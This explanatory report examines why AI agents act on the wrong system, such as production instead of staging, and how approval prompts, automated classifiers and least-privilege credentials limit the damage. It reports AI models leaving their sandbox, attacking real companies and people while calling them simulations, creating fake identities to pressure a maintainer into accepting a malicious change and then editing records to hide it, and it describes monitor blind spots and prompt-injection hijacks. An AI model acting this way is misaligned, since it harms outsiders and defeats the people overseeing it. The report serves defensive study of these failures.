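Anthropic varied how real the internet looked to Mythos 5 just before the model committed to publishing the package. With more realistic evidence, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations whichever evidence it saw. In one of these, it wrote that the registry looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

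When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation, Mythos 5 never published the package to that host. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model could therefore act on the fact that a system was real, but only when that fact was unambiguous. In most mismatches, no such line appears. If every reply from the shop's server A had included a statement that it held live orders, the developer would probably have noticed too.

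Anthropic then tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without it, the model never stopped. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when the reminder was one turn back, and in 40% when it was three turns back. The reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns even though, unlike the instruction that Yue's OpenClaw agent apparently lost, it was still in the model's context. If coding agents behave similarly, "use staging only" at the top of a long session offers less protection than operators would expect.

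The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, examining whether the internet was real, and later stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. This behaviour encouraged Anthropic in July, but it was probably luck. When Anthropic reran the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have gone on indefinitely.

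The original decision depended to some extent on the evidence, because the model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one. Anthropic also wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The model stopped every time this text asserted that the situation was real, and never when it asserted a simulation. The model's conclusion therefore strongly affected whether it stopped, but it was bad at reaching the right conclusion by itself. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model had examined the question, it decided in 75% of replays that the internet was a simulation.

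Giving the model a way to end the task made a large difference. Anthropic reran the exercise from the point where the target had shut down, with instructions changed to let the model end it without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun. During the real incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. Some apparent determination to finish a task may come from having no accepted way to stop.

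### Knowing that a system is real is not enough

Opus 4.7 identified its surroundings correctly and attacked anyway. When Anthropic inserted questions into the transcript, the model agreed 89% of the time that its target was a real operating company, but also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It usually assumed that the company had made an arrangement with the exercise's organisers, because it could reach the company's site and the names matched. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

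Anthropic then reran the transcript with clues of different kinds:

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Left the company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 77% |
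| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, because the model already knew. The clues about permission changed what it did.

The same distinction applies to agents in production. The Supabase developer had deliberately connected the agent to a live database, so even an agent that recognised production could have concluded that it was supposed to make changes there. An agent given only the label "production" has to work out what is allowed. The label could also include the restrictions, as in "Production: do not delete or rebuild anything."

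### Do newer models judge better?

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In one, the model was given a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A second model simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted how often the tested model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person, faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

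These figures are hard to apply to real systems because the tests were simulations. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake, and it was right. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The experiment cannot show whether a model that correctly spots a simulation and then misbehaves would have behaved well on the real internet, or would have been just as confident there that it was in a simulation, and wrong, as Mythos 5 was.

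Anthropic nevertheless considers it a fault for a model to treat a suspected simulation as permission to do harm. That seems right for any agent that cannot reliably tell a simulation from a real system. An agent that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation could do very serious damage, whereas behaving well in a simulation leads at worst to a failed exercise.

Model age alone doesn't explain the improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 (12%) and the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%) all had lower rates than either of the newest models, while Mythos 5's rate was unusually high. Both of these Opus models had been involved in the real incidents.

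Anthropic partly traces this to a decision during training. It had built some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, and released the second because staff found it more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison on 12 scenarios, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic also suspects that models learn to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

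One simulated test is closer to a coding agent's work. The model was given software engineering, data engineering or system operations tasks that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Models can therefore be reckless even when nobody has told them to attack a target. However, most coding tasks can be finished without crossing the boundary, and Anthropic does not know how often conditions like those in the test arise in real use.

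### A test that was meant to be online

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident in late July 2026, while comparing seven models on two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

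In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

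The testers had not told the models to stay away from real people, because they assumed the models' training made this unnecessary. UK AISI was therefore already relying on the agents' judgement, which failed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

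Willison was most surprised that UK AISI had run the agents without network restrictions. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the failure this incident shared with those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

UK AISI had not established how far Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was real, and in October its researchers reported a replay to find out. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started the replay just before the model submitted the malicious change. They replaced the earlier transcript with a summary, as compaction would. The model's own summary had used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the researchers made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating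 or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behavior did not change. It continued the attack, either preparing it or carrying it out, in all 25 samples with no clarifications and all 25 samples with 16 clarifications.

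Järviniemi and colleagues next added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the attack continued in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic similarly found that facts about the target had little effect on Opus 4.7, while a prohibition had a large one. Three failures in 25 is still a poor result for such a blunt instruction, although operators would normally put one in the prompt, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

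This is in some tension with Anthropic's finding that a single plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The difference may come from where the information was placed. Anthropic put its statement in the newest output, right before the model acted, while the clarifications were in a summary of earlier work. The effect of Anthropic's scope reminder also faded within a few turns, which fits this explanation. It remains a guess, though, because the two groups used different incidents and counted different actions.

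Mythos 5 often gave bad justifications for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds that they consider clearly invalid, all of which favoured carrying on. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed to a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a responsible exercise would never permit an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one. The model was assuming that the attack was part of the exercise, which was what it needed to establish.

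Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though less consistently. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends on how the question is worded. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

UK AISI also ran 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic measured 31% for Opus 5, but it counted several kinds of harmful act and used different scenarios, so neither number is a general rate of misbehavior for Opus 5.

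It is also unclear whether the newer Claude models have better judgement or are better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in only 2% of samples, and the later models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it treats the situation as a test may not behave well in real use. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

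### How far can an operator rely on the agent's judgement?

Most of this evidence comes from organisations investigating their own failures, and they worked closely together on the UK case. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report and is separate from the incident investigation. Still, Anthropic's second account was considerably less flattering to its models than its first, which is evidence of its candour.

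The tests also differ from ordinary work in ways that probably make agents look worse. The models had instructions to attack something, their product safeguards were off, and they often could not complete their tasks without breaking the rules. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

On the other hand, an agent doing real work also has reasons to assume that its actions have no real consequences. A coding agent spends much of its time on test data, and developers are usually right when they say a server is staging. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. At that rate, a company that runs a million sessions a year would have 7,600 in which the model showed such signs.

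An agent's judgement is also a poor backup for other safeguards, because the same false belief can defeat several of them at once. If the developer mislabels the environment in the prompt, the agent reasons from that label, and its reasoning makes its actions look sensible to anyone who reads it. Anthropic found this with one of its automated monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

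Agents can still catch some mistakes, and an operator can make this more likely with little effort. The experiments suggest telling the agent what it may not do as well as where it is, repeating this just before a dangerous step, and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. None of these measures requires the agent to work out that its operator is mistaken. Agents were least reliable when they had to infer from clues that the description of their environment was false, and when accepting this would have meant giving up on the task. An agent faces both difficulties when someone has mislabelled a production database. The shop's developer could sensibly tell the agent to stop if it sees any orders from the past hour, but should not give it an account with access to server B on the assumption that it will stop.

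## Do approval prompts and automated reviewers catch the mismatch?

If an agent is unlikely to notice that it is in the wrong environment, a person answering approval prompts or a separate model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can check its actions before they run. Either reviewer needs information about which system a command will reach and what it will do there, but the text of the command often doesn't include that information.

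In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines whether this command deletes only the build folder or deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the request and the command can't tell which will happen, because the text is the same in both cases.

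The shop's `DROP TABLE orders` has the same problem, since its text doesn't show which server it will reach.

### What people see in a prompt

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products use more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes to a file, mostly for file edits and for approving whole plans.

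*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of them, the user had let every action run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains.

A person's beliefs about the environment also affect how carefully they read approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 82% were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of the interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is sensible if the environment really is isolated, but if it isn't, the false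 belief that makes an approval dangerous also makes the person less likely to examine the request.

Among the respondents, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. Both figures are probably too low, since people may not notice such habits or want to admit them.

### How often do people refuse?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests are probably harmless and a user who read each one carefully might approve just as many.

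Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan only because they want a different design, so the rate doesn't measure their caution about danger. But it suggests that people think about a question when they can see what is at stake and have an opinion about it.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

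The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a person who clicked through prompts as the testers did would therefore have stopped about 5% of them.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains at least part of the difference. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

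People would probably do better on their own systems, because the testers had no data of their own to lose, and Salerno and colleagues' results suggest that people relax in such surroundings. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Still, these objections don't easily explain a difference as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. A more important limitation for mismatches is that the commands were clearly dangerous from their text, so neither percentage measures how often a person or a classifier would stop an ordinary command aimed at the wrong server.

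### People did better with plain descriptions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much more resistance to overreach among people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

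Plain language may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's study, but the studies differed in other ways too. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal, so participants had reason to stay alert. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

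Showing people fewer prompts did not appear to make them stricter on its own. In another group, a model handled the safest actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of those seven actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. The difference may be due to chance. An automated reviewer that correctly refers a doubtful action to a person may achieve little if the person sees nothing wrong with it.

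Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action this way. The seven kinds included destructive commands and changes to production configurations. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

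In the survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to examine the remaining prompts less closely, so the two protections weakened together. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about several kinds of action, including changes to production. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the survey can't show that one habit causes the other.

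### How the automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code lets an agent read files, and edit those inside the project, without a review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless a stored rule already covers them. Anthropic designed the review in two stages:

1. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
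2. If that answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before making the final decision.

When the automated reviewer refuses an action, it sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

The classifier checks each action against the user's request, more than 20 rules about what to block, and a few exceptions. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

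The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. This seems wise, because another Anthropic monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning. Anthropic withholds the command results mainly because outsiders can plant hostile instructions in them.

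This second choice is a disadvantage in a mismatch. Suppose the shop's agent lists the latest orders on server A and finds several from this morning, which is evidence that A is not the test database. The classifier doesn't receive that list, but it does receive the developer's message wrongly calling A the test database.

### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine.

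The classifier missed nine of 52 such actions, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic had a more precise estimate of how often the classifier wrongly blocked actions.

The 52 cases may also have been easier than average, because Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or something had flagged it afterwards. The collection could not include cases where an agent changed a live system and nobody noticed, and mismatches may well go unnoticed for a while.

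The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage removed nearly all of those wrongful blocks, but it also approved some dangerous actions that the first had caught. An operator working on production might prefer the stricter first stage alone, even if it wrongly refuses about one in 12 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing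 the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A mismatch is even harder to catch because the user has authorised almost exactly what the agent does. "Reset the test database" authorises `DROP TABLE orders`, but only on the test database. To refuse the command, the classifier would have to detect that the session is connected to a different database or that customers have started using the server.

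Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts of this kind. The classifier checks where a code upload is going, and it now also receives the state of a repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic added more context about the environment after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement suggests that such facts help, but the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result is weaker evidence about honest mistakes.

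Auto mode does stop some serious accidents. Inside Anthropic, it blocked an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a cluster runs its software. That command's scale was probably visible in its text, though, unlike the difference between two databases with the same tables.

A refusal also doesn't prove that the classifier prevented anything. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of one team's sessions contained a refusal, which Anthropic treats as evidence of "real work". But if the classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors were independent, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal. The refusals Gusto reports could therefore be mostly useful or mostly mistaken.

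### Did auto mode reduce harm in real sessions?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

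These sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes production changes. If many users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work where a mistake scores 7 or higher, and manual approval will look worse than it is.

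The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be slightly higher in auto mode. The comparison also counts only unrequested harm, so it may leave out many mismatches. In the shop, the developer explicitly asked for a reset, so a grader could reasonably have counted the lost orders as requested.

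Anthropic's advice about production seems odd given its finding that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two are compatible if an engineer like Kunsman, who checks a few important calls, pays much more attention than a tester answering a long series of prompts. That seems likely, but Anthropic's study did not test it. The advice also depends on the user knowing that the work affects production, since a developer who believes the server is staging has no reason to leave auto mode.

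### Has anyone tested the same command in two environments?

The most useful experiment would show a reviewer the same request and command in staging and in production, and measure whether the decision changed. None of the studies above did exactly this, but several came close.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on routine operations such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and permitted and forbidden targets were close together. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier doesn't review. When an agent couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the system's state instead.

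Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Ji, Li and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. They also tested an early version of auto mode, from April 2026.

Some requests concerned low-impact targets, such as a development queue, and others concerned high-impact ones, such as a production queue. Auto mode blocked 25% of unsafe actions on high-impact targets, compared with 12% on low-impact ones, but wrong refusals increased more, from 9% to 35% of safe actions. It seems to have been more cautious around production without being better at identifying the right target. The wording of the requests also changed with the target, so these results don't show what happens when the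 target changes but the wording stays the same.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the environment fixed, varied the instruction and let agents act with no reviewer. Wording that placed the work on a shared or production system made almost no difference to how often the agents acted (64.0%, compared with 65.5% otherwise). How clearly the instruction named the target mattered much more. When agents acted, they touched the wrong object 10% of the time if the instruction named the target precisely, and 75% of the time with the vaguest descriptions. Naming the exact target should also help a reviewer, who can then check the command against it.

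Wu, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the ideal one. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but safe code inside the tool, so a reviewer who read only the request and command could not tell the two apart.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model then receives a short report and decides whether to allow the command. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

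| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that read the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of a command's effects, the reviewing model could prevent harm only by also refusing most of the harmless commands paired with the harmful ones. Seeing predicted effects made it safer but no better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. When it could see what the command had actually done, it allowed nearly all the harmless commands and still prevented most of the harm. In one task, a routine database migration also deleted three tables, and the report of its effects showed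 the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The auto mode result doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier, because another company's model made the decisions.

These tasks varied the code a command ran, not whether its target was staging or production. Caper also can't try out a deletion on a remote database, because it couldn't undo it, so it blocks the connection and reports the address the command tried to reach. In the shop, this would help if the developer asked for a reset of server A and the command tried to connect to server B. But if customers had begun using server A, the address would match the request, and the report would give the reviewer no reason to refuse.

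## How far does least privilege limit the damage?

Human and automated reviewers both have to judge each action correctly. An operator can rely less on their judgement by giving the agent less authority. If the shop's agent has no login for server B, it can't empty B, even if the developer asks it to and a reviewer approves.

This approach follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). The main purpose was to limit the damage from "an accident or error". Most mismatches are accidents, so the principle suits them well.

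A stricter autonomy setting shrinks *S*, the set of actions that need no approval, while least privilege shrinks *A*, the set of actions that the agent's credentials permit. The difference matters when someone approves an action by mistake, because approval can't let the agent do anything its credentials don't permit.

### The confused deputy

A program can follow every access rule and still do damage if it holds authority for more than one purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its system folder, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that folder.

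The company's billing records were in the same folder. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it allowed the write, and the company lost its billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using. Blocking the billing file by name would not have solved this, because the folder held other sensitive files and would later hold more. Tymshare's engineers kept adding conditions until the rule for opening a file needed 14 logical "ands" and "ors".

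An agent with its operator's credentials is in a similar position. It takes requests from the operator, but it also reads web pages, bug reports and support notes by people who have no rights over the operator's systems. If it follows an instruction in one of these, the server carries out the action because the operator's credential is valid. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) cites an agent that sorted incoming reports for the coding project Cline and shared credentials with the project's release system. Someone hijacked the agent, which led to an unauthorised release affecting a tool with millions of users.

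A mismatch is a looser version of the same fault. The shop's developer is allowed to delete tables on B, so nobody is borrowing authority they lack. But the credential still doesn't record its purpose, so when the agent uses Monday's saved login to delete tables on Tuesday, B has no record that the developer logged in only to check a bill.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, and no customer could have supplied a ticket for the bills. The reasoning is sound, although Hardy was not neutral about capabilities, since he worked for a company that built an operating system on them.

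For the shop, this would mean giving the agent a login that opens only server A, instead of a broad login and an instruction to use "the test database". The login would then both identify the target and grant access to it. The developer could still give the agent B's login by mistake, and A's login would still work after customers started using A.

### Six ways to narrow an agent's reach

**Giving each agent its own account** allows it to have fewer permissions than its operator, and the logs then show which of them acted. This addresses inherited authority, which contributed to Kiro's outage at Amazon. It achieves little if an administrator copies the operator's permissions to the new account, as may happen when someone is in a hurry to get the agent working. An agent on the developer's laptop may also be able to read the developer's saved logins.

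**Each environment can have its own credentials and accounts.** If the developer then mistakes B for the test server, the agent's staging login fails there. This also makes a carried-over autonomy setting less dangerous, since an agent in bypass mode can do little on a server it can't log in to. Kaya and colleagues' database tests with restricted accounts support the broader idea of limiting an agent's access. But the separation fails if the agent can read a file that contains a production token, as happened at PocketOS. It also doesn't protect server A once A has real customers.

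With short-lived tokens issued for one task, Monday's login would have expired before Tuesday's session. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines a related problem in long-running agents, which may reuse permissions that a user gave for an earlier task. The paper's strictest policy keeps none of those permissions.

Expiry limits when an agent can act, but not what it can do. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) shows the difference. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, in which the text they retrieved contained instructions to do something outside their task. Hagverdiyev recorded each request a model made after reading the text, then sent the identical request to the service with several kinds of token.

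One kind of token named the task and had an expiry date, but did not restrict actions or resources. With that token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions resulted in a harmful action, depending on the model. With tokens that listed the permitted actions and resources, none did, and the service did not refuse any permitted requests. Extra protections against token theft made no further difference in this test. The list prevented the harm, but the researcher wrote it knowing exactly what each task required, which an operator usually has to guess.

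**Read-only access by default** prevents an agent from deleting live orders, whichever of the four routes took it to the wrong system. Of the six access limits, only this one would have protected server A after customers arrived. It suits investigations, but the shop's reset requires deletion, so somebody eventually has to grant write access, which brings the danger back. A read-only agent can also do harm if it copies private data somewhere it shouldn't.

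**Network separation.** If the agent's machine has no connection to production, a production password it finds is useless there. The separation has to cover management services as well as databases. PocketOS's agent sent its command to Railway, whose interface controlled both staging and production, so blocking the production database's address would not have stopped the command. Somebody also has to check that the separation exists. In Anthropic's security tests, both companies involved mistakenly believed the models had no internet access.

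**Backups the agent cannot reach** don't prevent a mismatch, but they can turn a permanent loss into an outage. PocketOS recovered its data because Railway kept copies that the agent's token could not delete. Changes made since the last backup are still lost, and backups cannot undo a sent email or a payment.

Server A is again the difficult case, because few teams back up made-up orders. When A becomes production without anyone noticing, it may well have no backups.

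### Permissions written for one task

An operator can also narrow permissions for each task instead of each account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to do this: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent chose, what arguments the agent passes to it, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives. Arguments matter most for mismatches because the shop's agent would use the same tool to reset A or B, and perhaps only the server's name would differ.

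Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks arguments. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive.
2. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why.
3. As the agent learns more about the task, the language model may propose a new policy.
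4. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, compares the two policies. If every call that the new policy allows was already allowed, the change takes effect automatically. Any expansion needs approval.

If *P* is the set of calls the old policy allows and *P′* the set the new one allows, a policy change needs no approval when *P′* ⊆ *P*. A confused or hijacked language model therefore can't give the agent more authority by itself.

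Suppose a user asks an agent to do what Alice asks for in a particular email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be sent to the user on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One recent email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt.

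Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that with Progent, task completion fell slightly when there were no attacks, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because fewer agents were diverted from their work.

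These results came from a deliberately careless setup that accepted every expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so the burden was fairly small. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted instructions may lead Progent to loosen its own limits. The solver's check addresses this only if whoever approves the expansions sometimes rejects them.

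Later tests had less favorable results. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, a stricter design that keeps untrusted data from affecting the agent's next actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway that allows payments only to known recipients.

| Test on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, as Shi and colleagues ran it | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | 79.4% before, 76.3% after |
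| Progent, as adapted for *SecureClaw* | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL, as adapted for *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |
| Known recipients only (*aiAuthZ*, banking) | 0% before and after | 100% before, 80% after |

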